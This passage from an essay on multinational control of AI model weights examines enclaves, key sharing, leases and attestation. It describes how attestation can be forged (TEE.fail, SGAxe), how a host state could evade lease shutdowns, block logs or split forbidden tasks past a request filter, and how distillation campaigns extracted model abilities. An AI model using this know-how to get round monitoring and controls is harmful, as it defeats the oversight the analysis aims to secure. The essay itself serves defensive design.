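The enclave also has to verify whose public keys it is using. NEAR One describes how its own system could be attacked without such a check. An enclave there has a private key a and sends out the public key A = a·G, where G is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. One of the nodes, the coordinator, combines the others' contributions into two points, Y and C, from which the enclave computes its storage key as C − a·Y. A dishonest coordinator could ignore the contributions, pick a number y, set Y = y·G and choose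 any C it liked. The enclave would then encrypt its files under the key C − a·Y, which equals C − y·A, so the coordinator could calculate it from C, y and A. NEAR's enclaves prevent this by checking C − a·Y against the network's public key before they use it.

In a joint project, the host could try something similar by replacing the members' nine public keys with its own. The enclave would then split the key into nine shares, all of which the host could decrypt. The approved image should therefore contain the members' public keys, so that replacing one changes the fingerprint and the attestation fails.

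The host could also restart training from an old checkpoint, such as one saved three weeks earlier. Its encryption would still be valid, so the enclave might not notice. This could waste money or undo later safety training. Vaswani and colleagues number their checkpoints, and the parties see the number when they agree to resume. They don't guarantee that the checkpoint is the latest, because that would need storage the host can't tamper with. The members' own servers can provide that storage. Each time the enclaves save a checkpoint, they send its number and fingerprint to all nine members, who then refuse to send shares for any earlier one. The Privacy Sandbox coordinators similarly kept a record of the reports each enclave had processed, to stop advertising companies from processing the same ones repeatedly.

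### Which events need a vote

The members can vote on changes and let their verifiers automatically approve repeats of what they have already approved, such as restarts. The model would be switched off most of the time if ministers had to approve each restart, and the members would have no say in how the project uses it if verifiers also approved changes automatically.

| Event | New vote? | Reason |
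|---|---|---|
| First use of a model version | Yes | The members decide whether to run it at all |
| New image or firmware | Yes | New code could leak the weights |
| New server, or more servers than the permit allows | Yes, in batches | The host could add machines that it has tampered with |
| Start of a training run | Yes | It creates a new model |
| Restart of a permitted server | No | The members have approved the same code on the same machine |
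| Resuming from the latest checkpoint | No | It continues a run that the members have approved |
| Resuming from an older checkpoint | Yes | It could undo later training |
| Renewing a lease | No, unless a member has withdrawn consent | It continues a use that the members have approved |
| Releasing the weights outside enclaves | Yes, under the treaty's strictest rule | No member could undo it |

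A member's verifier can approve requests automatically at any hour only if the member's key share is on a networked computer, where a spy may reach it. A share in a safe is harder to steal, but an official has to fetch it. Members could keep their shares in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that store keys, and set each device to release its share only for a request that matches the permit. They could still require an official to fetch the share by hand for a new model version, because that happens rarely.

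### Leases

Under the permit, each server would run on a lease of, for example, one day. Before the lease ends, the enclave sends every member a new attestation with fresh nonces, and members that still agree send back a signed renewal. The enclave needs six renewals but no key shares, because the weights are already in its memory. If it gets fewer than six, it erases the weights and resets the GPUs.

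A lease works better than an order to stop because the host controls the network. The host could withhold a stop order signed by four members, but it can't forge a renewal, so four members can stop the model by not renewing the lease.

The members control only some of this themselves. A server that restarts can't get the key unless six members send their shares again, and a server with outdated firmware or a withdrawn image gets no further renewals. But the shutdown itself depends on the enclave, which has to detect the deadline, erase the weights and reset the GPUs. Unlike the key split, which relies on mathematics, the lease therefore works only if the chips and the approved program work correctly. If someone has broken into the enclave, it may do none of these steps, and the members can't stop the model by withholding their shares because it doesn't need them once the weights are readable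 in memory.

The enclave also needs a clock that the host can't change. An ordinary virtual machine gets the time from the host, which could set the clock back every night and make a one-day lease last for a year. Newer AMD and Intel processors can give a protected virtual machine a counter that the host can't adjust, and the approved image should use it. The host can still pause the virtual machine, and the software can't erase anything until the host resumes the machine. Whether a host state could use a paused server, or prevent a server from stopping, depends on what its engineers can do to the hardware.

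Renewed attestation also does not detect an intruder who takes control of the running program, because the CPU measures the program only when it starts. Restarting the virtual machine at every fifth or tenth renewal would remove an intruder who is only in its memory. The operator could restart a few servers at a time while the others keep working.

### How long a lease should be

Google's enclaves kept their decryption keys for eight hours before fetching them again, according to Google's *How it works*. Google did this to speed up processing, but the effect is similar to an eight-hour lease. If the coordinators had withdrawn a version of the code, an enclave running that version could have kept using its stored key until the eight hours were up.

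A shorter lease stops an unwanted server sooner but makes the system depend more on the members' key servers being reachable. Suppose 300 servers each request renewal halfway through their lease.

| Lease | Longest a server runs after the members withdraw consent | Longest outage that stops no server | Checks per member per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 14,400 |
| 8 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 1,800 |
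| 1 day | 1 day | 12 hours | 600 |
| 1 week | 1 week | 3½ days | 86 |

On 20 October 2025, users of the advertising enclaves lost access for 2 hours and 35 minutes. Google's *Privacy Sandbox Status Dashboard* (2025) attributes this to a problem outside Google's own infrastructure. If an outage of that length hit the key servers of a joint project with one-hour leases, all 300 servers holding the model would erase it before the outage ended, whereas none would with eight-hour leases. Under a 6-of-9 rule, an outage would have to affect at least four members to block key release. That could easily happen if four governments rented their key servers from the same cloud company, so they should use different ones.

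An enclave that can't reach the members has to let its lease expire. It can't distinguish a failed key server from a cable that the host has unplugged, so if it extended its own lease, the host could keep the model indefinitely by disconnecting the building from the network. The members have to accept that a real outage will sometimes stop the model.

An outage during training delays the run but need not erase its progress, because the enclaves can save an encrypted checkpoint shortly before the lease ends and continue from it once six members are back. A run that spreads one model across all its servers stops as soon as the first lease lapses, so those servers should renew together.

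Short leases also give a blocking coalition more chances to use its power. With one-day leases renewed at the halfway point, any four members could threaten twice a day to switch the model off. The treaty could oblige members to renew automatically until the permit ends and to state their reasons if they don't, though the protocol can't enforce this.

One day seems a sensible starting point for ordinary use. Half a day is enough time to repair most computer failures, and 600 checks a day is a small load for a verifier. For a model that could do serious damage in a day, such as one with advanced cyberattack skills, the members might prefer eight hours and pay for more reliable key servers.

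## Failures in the chips, their makers and the certificates

The nine members jointly control the key, but every server that passes attestation ends up with the whole model in its memory. The release protocol has the enclave erase the weight key after decryption, but an attacker who can read the rest of the memory can still copy the weights. After the first release, a thief can therefore steal the model by breaking one approved server, without the cooperation of any member.

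### One server among a thousand

Suppose the project runs 1,000 servers, and each year an attacker has a 0.1% chance of getting the contents of any particular one. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 1,000 servers stay safe for the year is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one is breached is about 63%. The 0.1% is only an illustration, but the same calculation works for other fleet sizes and risks per server.

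| Servers | At least one fails, at 0.1% each | At least one fails, at 0.01% each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Adding key holders doesn't lower any of these figures. Suppose each of the nine governments has a 10% chance of losing its share to a spy, which would be a poor record. Under the 6-of-9 rule, spies would have about a 1 in 15,600 chance of collecting enough shares. Raising the threshold to seven would cut that to about 1 in 330,000, but the chance of losing the model through a server would still be 63%.

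The calculation assumes that each server is compromised independently. That is reasonable for a bribed technician or a machine that someone tampered with on delivery, but not for a flaw in the chip's design, because all the servers have the same chips. If there is also a 5% chance each year that someone finds a flaw that opens all of them, the total risk is about 65% for 1,000 servers and 14% for 100. A smaller fleet reduces the risk, but not below 5%.

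*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay on enclaves in blockchain networks, explains that redundancy makes results more reliable but doesn't protect secrets. If several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to expose a wrong answer. But each additional operator that holds a secret is one more that can leak it.

### Separate keys for each server

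The project could encrypt a separate copy of the weights for each server, so the members would split 1,000 keys instead of one. A thief who stole the key for server 212 could open only that server's copy, but every copy contains the same weights, so the thief would have the current model. The stolen key would be useless for later versions, and the members could stop sending keys to server 212 and keep sending them to the others.

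Splitting the model across servers would limit the loss further. If eight servers each held an eighth of the weights, a thief who broke into one would get only that eighth. Each server would have to keep the same part permanently, because a compromised server that received a different part after each restart could eventually collect all eight. The servers would also have to exchange intermediate results for every answer, which would slow the model down. A thief whose method works on one server will probably try it on the other seven.

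Giving each server its own key does not protect against forged attestation. An attacker can present a false report in server 212's name, and the members will send the attacker that server's key, so there is no need to break into the server while it is running the model. If the model is split among eight servers, the attacker needs eight false reports. The members' list of approved devices is little obstacle to the host, because all of those chips are in its building.

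### TEE.fail

TEE.fail, an attack that researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October 2025, made such forgery cheap. The attacker needs physical access to the server to install a device that records the encrypted traffic between the processor and its memory. The encryption that Intel and AMD use on servers is deterministic, so the same data in the same place in memory always produces the same ciphertext. The attacker can therefore recognise repeated values and use them to work out secrets.

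Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for recording memory traffic at around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe doing it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts and ordinary soldering tools, which they consider within the reach of computer hobbyists. The attack took about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

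The researchers tested servers with Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors and AMD's Zen 5 processors, which use DDR5, the current type of server memory. Two attacks published a few weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on the older DDR4. On the Intel machines, the researchers broke both TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs.

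The researchers extracted the key that gives an Intel server's attestations their authority, which is the most serious result for a joint project. The machines they took it from had every security update and Intel's best trust rating, "UpToDate". With that key they could sign a report for any software on a machine with no protection. One of their forged reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest trust level.

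On AMD's machines, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, running inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's newest defence was on, but it hides encrypted memory from the host's software and not from a device attached to the memory. The attack exposed secrets inside the enclave, but the forged attestations in the paper are Intel's.

The researchers also got past NVIDIA's attestation without attacking a GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from an NVIDIA GPU in a different computer as their own, then ran two applications, including one for chatting with a language model, that passed NVIDIA's check without any enclave protection. The joint project's design relies on the approved image to check that the GPU belongs to the same server, and on the CPU's report to show that this image is running. If the CPU's report is false, the image may not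 be running, and nothing connects the GPU's report to the server.

In the nine-member example, the host would need the signing key of only one listed Intel processor. It could then forge a report with the approved measurements, fresh nonces and its own public key, and present it alongside a real GPU's report. All nine verifiers would work correctly and still accept the forgery. The members would encrypt their shares to the host, which could then decrypt the weights on an ordinary computer without any member breaking a rule or having a share stolen.

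### What the makers answered

Both CPU makers said that the attack is outside what their products promise to stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and states that the research doesn't change Intel's position on physical attacks of this kind. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. NVIDIA's published threat model also excludes sophisticated physical attacks, although it is doubtful that an attack using $1,000 of second-hand equipment counts as sophisticated.

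This position makes sense for the makers' ordinary customers. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company wants protection from other tenants and from software attacks, and can rely on the company's guards to keep strangers away from the machines. Chuang and colleagues therefore advise enclave users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. The members of a joint project, however, want enclaves because they don't fully trust whoever runs the building.

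The chips now in servers will keep this weakness as long as they are in use. Intel told the researchers that it can't change the memory encryption by updating the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. Software inside the enclave could avoid producing recognisable patterns, but The Hacker News (2025) reports that this is likely to be expensive. It also reports no evidence that anyone has used the attack outside the laboratory.

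A future chip could do better. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption that doesn't repeat itself in this way, but Intel dropped it on servers to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues think combining strong encryption with large memories needs more research. The members could require such memory encryption in their next purchase, but neither company sells servers with it now.

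*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (May 2026) describes an attack that extracts the root attestation secret from EPYC Milan, an older generation of AMD's server processors, using only software and no physical access. An AMD processor derives its signing key from this secret and its firmware versions, so a machine with old firmware normally can't sign as an updated one. Anyone with the root secret can calculate the signing key for any version. Requiring recent firmware then gives no protection, because a forged report can show whatever version the members require.

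The members should leave Milan processors off their list and expect similar discoveries about the processors that remain on it. In 2020, *SGAxe* showed how to extract Intel's attestation key with a software attack and pass off fake enclaves as genuine. Since then, researchers have repeatedly broken attestation on machines that the makers considered trustworthy. The assumed 5% yearly chance of a common flaw may be too low.

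### A master key in every enclave

Secret Network, the blockchain whose test network researchers joined with a forged attestation in 2025, had a more serious problem in 2022. It runs programs on encrypted data so that its computers can process a payment without their owners seeing it. Each computer has an Intel enclave, and all the enclaves hold the same secret, the consensus seed, from which the network derives its decryption keys.

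In August 2022, researchers published a flaw in some Intel processors that let software read leftover data inside the chip. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes how another group then bought one vulnerable machine, registered it on a blockchain network by following the ordinary instructions, and extracted the network's consensus seed. The seed could decrypt every private transaction since the current chain began. The group signed a message with a key derived from the seed to prove that it had succeeded, then disposed of the secrets for the main network.

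A joint project that gave every enclave the same key would have Secret Network's design. The number of honest computers made no difference there, because the researchers needed only one computer of their own to get the key. Intel's attestation had accepted their machine even though Intel knew about the flaw.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | Researchers tell Intel privately about the flaw |
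| 9 August 2022 | They publish it |
| 1 October 2022 | A second group confirms that it affects Secret Network |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops admitting new machines |
| 2 November 2022 | It admits processors that don't have the flaw |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's attestation begins to separate patched machines from unpatched ones |
| 7 March 2023 | Intel's original date for that step |

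Anyone could have registered a vulnerable machine during the eight weeks between 9 August and 4 October. The seed would have remained on that machine in encrypted form, and the owner could have extracted it months later. Secret Network wrote in 2022 that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited the flaw maliciously, but the researchers say there is no way to be certain. The network's developers estimated that 4% of the machines registered before the freeze were potentially vulnerable, which does not account for attackers who took care to hide.

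Changing the seed protects later transactions but not earlier ones, and changing the key of a joint project's model has the same limit. The project's design is better in that its enclaves hold the weights only in memory and erase them when the lease ends, so an attacker has to succeed while the server is running the model. But a host that plans to steal the weights can easily attack then.

In 2025, Chuang and colleagues extracted Secret Network's master key again, this time by attaching their device to a machine with an enclave. Secret Network responded that neither data nor funds were at risk and that its operators didn't need to do anything. After the similar WireTap attack a month earlier, it had pointed to protective measures in a recent upgrade. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are now introducing lists of specific approved processors. The members' permit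 also requires such a list.

The same failure occurred in a consumer product that relied on attestation to release keys. PowerDVD, a program for playing films, used Intel enclaves to hide the keys to Blu-ray discs from the computer's owner. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes extracting the attestation keys from an outdated PC and running the program's enclave code outside any enclave. The service that supplied the disc keys couldn't detect this and sent them. CyberLink, which makes PowerDVD, accepted outdated machines because it couldn't expect home users to keep updating their firmware. The joint project can instead refuse every server that lacks the latest update.

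### What the chip makers control

Under the members' rules, no government can release the key alone. A chip maker has several powers that come close to releasing it alone, and the members' votes do not limit them. The members can defend themselves against only some of these powers.

| What the maker controls | What could go wrong | What the members can do |
|---|---|---|
| The root key that certifies its chips | A thief certifies a chip that doesn't exist | Record each chip's public key on delivery and accept no other |
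| The key that signs firmware | The maker signs firmware that leaks data | Accept only listed versions that many other customers also use |
| The list of revoked certificates | The maker adds a broken chip too late, or a sound one on a government's orders | Keep a list of their own |
| Copies of the chips' private keys, if it kept any | Someone signs as an approved chip | Nothing, without different hardware |

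Recording each chip's public key protects better than recording its device number. A thief with the root key could issue a false certificate that reuses an approved chip's number, but the public key in it would not match the recorded one. If the members record the right keys at delivery, they depend on the root key only at that moment, and a later theft does no harm. They have to record the keys again after some updates, because CPU makers tie their attestation keys to firmware versions.

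Firmware is harder to check, because the GPU will run anything that NVIDIA has signed. If the company made a special version for one customer's servers, the fingerprint would change and the members' verifiers would reject it. A version that every customer uses is safer, because many more people would be looking for a trap in it. But the verifiers receive only the fingerprints that the earliest firmware reports, and a flaw or trap in that firmware could make it report the expected ones.

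The security firm CENSUS studied attestation on early-access Google servers with Intel processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but CENSUS found that outsiders can't verify the firmware that the attestation chain depends on, and that the way the chips sign their reports concentrates trust in the vendors.

Attestation can also miss something the host supplies. The BadAML attack uses the tables that describe the hardware to a virtual machine when it starts. These tables can contain code that reads the machine's private memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, Google's cloud neither measures the tables nor publishes signed values for them. Intel's firmware measures them if the operator configures it correctly. The members should require this measurement and have someone check that the attestation report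 covers everything the host supplies at start-up.

Chip makers have reason to revoke vulnerable machines more slowly than the members of a joint project would want. Intel's original timetable in 2022 would have left vulnerable machines trusted for seven months after the flaw was published, because the companies that sell computers need time to distribute updates. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* found that those companies took almost two months on average to release a fix. The members would rather lose the model for a week than run it on a vulnerable chip, so they should delete such a chip from their own list on the day they learn of the flaw.

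A maker could also revoke the certificates of sound chips to stop the project. The members' verifiers can't distinguish a political revocation from an honest one, so it is safer to stop the affected servers at once and let six members restore them after an investigation. The delay from stopping a sound server is less serious than the possible theft of the weights from a compromised one.

### Orders from a maker's government

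On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The company argued that the order was so broad that it had to switch the models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the order.

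The government didn't publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), so the public knew its terms mainly from Anthropic's description. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary of the company's account, the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. The Commerce Department ended it on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

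A government can therefore cut off foreign users of a system by writing to the company that runs it, without publishing a law or waiting for a court. A similar letter could require a chip maker such as NVIDIA to stop sending certificate information or firmware updates to foreign members. Those members accept certificate information that is a few days old, so they could keep operating through a short interruption, but not one of 18 days.

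The June order isn't evidence that the United States would order a company to help steal the weights, or that the company would obey. The June order told a company to stop a service, which it did openly, and the news was public the same day. An order to certify a false chip or sign special firmware would require engineers to do secret work that could ruin their employer if it came out.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* considers the secret kind more closely. Its author works at Ritual, a company that builds a blockchain with enclaves, so the doubts apply to the author's own product. The essay discusses national security letters, US government demands for records that usually forbid the recipient to tell anyone. The government issued over 11,000 in 2023. The author imagines one order to the cloud company, which controls everything around the enclave,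 and another to the CPU maker for the chip's root keys. Together the two orders would open the enclave, though neither would be enough alone.

The author calls the second half speculative because it assumes that Intel and AMD keep copies of those keys. The legal route is also doubtful, because the statutes behind national security letters cover things like telephone and financial records, and a demand for signing keys would probably need another legal basis. But the general argument doesn't depend on national security letters. If the building, the network and the chip maker are all under one government's authority, the other members can't assume that the enclave keeps that government out.

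The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on its enclaves. She thinks the technology can't remove the host from the parties a customer has to trust, and that it exists to make forced disclosure technically too expensive. She also argues that a cloud company wouldn't order staff to steal from customers when one whistleblower could destroy the business. That argument is convincing for companies, but a government that takes an AI model it considers vital to national security wouldn't lose customers by doing so.

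Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. Buying CPUs from both Intel and AMD protects the members against a flaw in one company's design, but not against an order from the American government to both. If the servers were in Japan, the American government would have jurisdiction over the makers and the Japanese government over the building, so some attacks would require the two to cooperate secretly. An attack like TEE.fail would still be possible, because the host can carry it out without the maker's help.

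### Hardware from different makers

Requiring hardware from more than one maker works well when each maker's chip holds a separate part of the secret. The messaging service Signal built such a system, SVR3, so that users who lose their phones can recover their keys. It spreads the protection across different types of enclaves at different cloud companies, so breaking one type isn't enough to expose a key. Its designers reported in 2024 that they had rolled out part of the system to millions of users.

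The pieces come together only on the user's own phone, which the user already trusts. A joint project has no device that every party already trusts. Its pieces come together in the server that runs the model, and whoever breaks that server gets everything, no matter how many makers' chips protected the pieces beforehand.

The members can still copy Signal's approach for their shares by keeping them in hardware security modules from different makers. If all nine governments used the same model, a flaw in it could expose the six shares needed under a 6-of-9 rule. No more than five governments should therefore use the same maker's product. This is cheap and requires nothing from chip makers.

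On the servers, the members could try to make a thief defeat both the CPU and the GPU. The project would encrypt the weights twice, and the members would send the outer key to the CPU's enclave and the inner key directly to the GPU. Someone with a forged CPU report would get only the outer key. The GPU would also have to check which program it was running, because otherwise the attacker could load one that copied the decrypted weights back out.

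NVIDIA's GPUs don't offer a second layer of protection against a forged CPU report today, because their own reports don't cover the programs that customers run on them and they receive the weights from software on the CPU. Graphcore's prototype, which Vaswani and colleagues describe, came closer, since each party sent its keys straight to the security processor beside the AI chip. Even with a second layer, the weights would be readable inside the GPU while the model ran, so a thief who could break the GPU wouldn't need to break the CPU. But TEE.fail, *SGAxe* and the attack on AMD's Milan processors all target CPUs, and with a second layer a forged CPU report wouldn't have been enough to get the weights.

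Splitting the running model between servers with different makers' chips would protect the weights better, because a flaw in one maker's product would expose only part of them. The project would have to write and review two versions of its software, and it would need a second supplier of AI chips with enclaves. Putting the whole model on both servers with Intel CPUs and servers with AMD CPUs would weaken security, because a thief could attack whichever was easier to break.

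### Rival-built components and open chips

The flexHEG proposals, which call for a sealed enclosure and a second processor, assume that states will distrust each other's chips. Designers could duplicate the critical parts, or let rival states each build a version, so that the chip unlocked only if all the versions agreed. A backdoor in the American version would then be useless without another in the Japanese version.

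The enclosure would also address the physical weakness that TEE.fail exposed. Server memory sits on the board, outside the processor's package, so the researchers could attach their device to it. If opening the case made the chip erase its keys, a thief would first have to get through the enclosure without triggering the erasure. Redundant processors would still leave some dependence on one company. They can control when the AI chip unlocks, but the AI chip still holds the weights, and if one company made it, a flaw in that chip could be enough to expose them.

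An open design for the security processor, such as OpenTitan, would let every member study the circuit that holds the signing key. The members would also have to check that the chips in their servers match the published design. They could take apart a random sample of chips from each delivery, although this destroys the sampled chips. The GPU's design would still be closed, and an open security processor wouldn't change how the CPU encrypts its memory.

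Checks on where a server stands are nearer to practical use. After TEE.fail, some blockchain projects began to accept only machines in known cloud data centres. An attestation from a Google server doesn't normally prove that the server is in one. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* explains that someone could download Google's published firmware, run it at home and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's building. Intel has designed a Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which the operator signs a statement that a particular processor is in its custody. Resetting the processor's identity invalidates the statement. The tools for it hadn't come out when the essay appeared.

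In a joint project, the operator should not be the one to sign the statement, because it is subject to the host state's laws. The members could sign it instead, after their own inspectors had seen each server installed and sealed. The statement would be true on the day of the inspection, and the members would need to renew it for as long as the project ran.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of checks that states could use to verify each other's compliance with rules on AI. Security features built into AI chips are only one layer. The others include separate monitoring devices and measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance this way, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been seriously tested.

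Aarne and Petrie, in their work on flexHEG, expect more from the hardware. They blame the weakness of today's designs on commercial conditions, which states could remove by developing the critical parts together. On this view, TEE.fail was possible because companies put memory size ahead of security, and the designers of a chip for governments that distrust each other would put security first.

They may be right that much better chips are possible, but a treaty about training and joint control of weights need different things from a chip. If a state gets around the chips' safeguards to cheat on a training treaty, a monitoring device or a whistleblower may still expose it, and the other parties can respond. If a host copies the weights, discovering it later doesn't get them back. Extra layers of protection therefore help a joint project only if a thief must get past all of them to take the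 weights from the server, as with an enclosure, stronger memory encryption and an inspector's seal.

The members could test the hardware before they trust it with a model. They could put dummy secrets in a few servers of the type they plan to buy, then give laboratories in several member states a year and a generous budget to extract them. Any member that suspected the host would have a reason to try hard. If a laboratory succeeded, the project would lose a few servers and some time. Failed attempts would at least give the members a better estimate of the risk per server than an assumed 0.1%.

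## What the host state can do once the weights are loaded

Even if the laboratories break nothing and every chip works as its maker promises, so that nobody outside an enclave can read the weights, the host state still controls the building, electricity and network cables. In the nine-member example, 300 servers hold the model on one-day leases and request renewal every twelve hours. Suppose the host's government then falls out with the other eight members and sends soldiers into the data centre.

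### Seizing the building and refusing to stop

The soldiers can't query the model, because the approved image accepts only requests signed by permitted users. But some of those users work in the host's ministries, and the host can block the other members' requests so that its ministries have all 300 servers to themselves.

The other members stop renewing the leases as soon as they hear of the seizure. If the servers renewed at evenly spaced times, each has between 12 and 24 hours left on its lease, or 18 on average, and the host gets 225 server-days of work before the last server erases the weights. If the image limits each member to a ninth of the capacity, the host gets 25 server-days. A fixed limit wastes capacity while other members are asleep, so the members might apply it only when the servers lose contact with most members.

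The limit works only if the host can't reset its usage count. Das (2026) warns in *Beyond Attestation*, a single-author draft for the IETF, that an attacker might restore an old copy of a virtual machine or restart a program to regain an allowance it has already used. In the joint project, a restarted server has no weights until six members send their shares again, so restarting doesn't help the host.

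Ignoring an order to shut down doesn't help the host, because the lease runs out without its cooperation. But the host can filter messages to keep using the model for up to a day after a member withdraws consent. Suppose exactly six members renew the leases at noon. At one o'clock, one of them learns that the host is using the model to plan a military operation and withdraws its consent. If the host drops that message, the servers keep working until noon the next day, and only a shorter lease would stop them sooner.

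The members would learn of such a use from logs that the enclaves send them. The host can block the logs too, so a member's verifier should renew a lease only after the log for the previous half-day has arrived. The host can then hide what its ministries do between the last log and the end of the lease, but nothing later. No government will want eight others to read its questions, so the logs would have to record the user and the kind and number of requests, but not their text. Such general logs might not have revealed the military operation.

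The host can also cut the power to deny everyone the model. The memory loses its contents, so the host doesn't get the weights, but the others' work stops and any training progress since the last checkpoint is lost. The others can restart the model from their copies of the encrypted file if they already have approved servers in another country and enough key shares without the host's. They won't have enough if the host is the United States and the split requires an American share.

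### Why an enclave has trouble measuring a day

All these limits on the host depend on the enclave erasing the weights on time. A program normally gets the time from the operating system or from a time server on the internet, and the host controls the route to both. A signature on a time message proves who sent it but not that it is recent. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, the host's network driver can delay such messages indefinitely.

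Most research on keeping time securely inside an enclave concerns Intel's older SGX enclaves. Their built-in function for trusted time has been unavailable since 2020, according to *COoL-TEE* (2025). Newer versions of SGX let a program read the processor's counter directly, but *TriHaRd* (2025) describes how the host can interrupt the enclave at any moment and change the counter before the enclave resumes. The program can detect the interruption, but it needs another clock to measure how long the interruption lasted.

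A separate security chip in the server could supply that clock, but the host owns the chip. According to *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), the chip's owner can make its clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow. At the slowest setting, a 24-hour lease would last about 35½ hours.

Triad, the system examined there, has a group of enclaves compare their clocks, and each adopts the most advanced one. A single fast clock can therefore move all the others forward. In a joint project, that would end every lease early, so the host could shut down the model this way but not keep it running. The analysis also found ways to manipulate how Triad sets the speed of its clocks, which could help the host keep the model running.

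The protected virtual machines in this design can use the newer processors' tamper-proof counter, but the program still has to start counting at the right moment. Suppose a server requests renewal at noon and the host holds back the members' replies until ten in the evening. If the enclave starts the new one-day lease when the replies arrive, the host gains ten hours. The enclave should put a new random number in each request and count from the counter's value when it sends the request, so that delaying the replies only shortens the host's lease.

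Even with a reliable counter, the host can pause the virtual machine a minute before the lease ends. If the host resumes it three months later, the program will detect that the lease has expired and erase the weights. Until then, the weights stay in the GPUs' memory, which is unencrypted on Hopper chips. The lease therefore limits how long the host can use the model, but its engineers can keep working on a machine that contains it. A timer inside the GPU that wiped the memory without relying on the virtual machine would prevent this, and the members could ask NVIDIA to build one.

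### Consent to loading and consent to use

When six members send their shares, they agree that a particular program may run a particular model on a particular server, but they don't approve the questions users will later ask the model. Das similarly notes that verifiers check attestation when a session begins, not each time information leaves the enclave. A genuine user on a sound server can therefore still take more information than the members meant to allow.

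Forethought's draft treaty has this gap too. Its list of major decisions includes when to deploy a model and what constraints its designers must build into its behaviour, but not what a member may do with the model once it is deployed, so the United States could decide that alone.

The members could give consent more often or in more detail, at the price of more delay.

| What the members vote on | Delay before users can start | Time until a withdrawal takes effect | What the host can still do |
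|---|---|---|---|
| Each load | Days or weeks, once per permit | Until the server next restarts | Use the model for anything its permitted users request |
| Each lease | None, if verifiers renew automatically | Up to a day | The same, but only until the lease ends |
| Each class of request | Days or weeks when a class first opens, then none | As long as that class's own lease, perhaps an hour | Disguise a request so that it falls into an open class |
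| Every request | Seconds if verifiers approve automatically, hours or days if officials do | At once, for requests not yet approved | Use the answers it already has |

A vote on every request would be less strict than it sounds, because the members would in effect be voting on classes of requests. If the model receives a million requests a day, that is almost twelve a second, too many for officials to read, so the verifiers would approve them by rule.

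Voting by class needs a filter in the approved image that sorts requests inside the enclave. Suppose the host's cyber agency wants to use the model to find flaws in the software that runs another country's electricity grid. With a vote per load, the agency can send the request without another vote. With a vote per lease, the other members may notice more security questions in the next log, but they can respond only by switching the model off for everybody. With a vote per class, the enclave refuses the request until six members have opened that class to the agency, while ordinary work continues.

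The filter is the weak point because an agency can break a forbidden task into harmless-looking questions, and some forbidden tasks look harmless even when whole. Aarne and Petrie, discussing rules for AI chips, point out that misuse often lies in what somebody does with the result and not in the computation. For example, an assessment of a port's capacity could serve a trade ministry or an invasion. Bans on a few classes of use are easier to enforce because those uses need special software. The members can block retraining, for instance, by leaving the training program out of the image.

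The founders would probably do best with automatic daily leases for ordinary work and separate votes for a short list of dangerous classes of request. A longer list would cause more disputes over how to classify a request, and the host could use each dispute to complain that the other founders were obstructing legitimate work.

### Copying the model through its answers

A permitted user can also imitate the model by training another model on its answers, a technique called distillation. AI companies use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used it to copy the abilities of Anthropic's Claude models, with over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax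 redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation that began by July 2026 and targeted the model's reasoning, which users don't normally see. The operators manipulated the model through ordinary requests, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. These are the companies' own accounts, and Moonshot has denied developing its models this way, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

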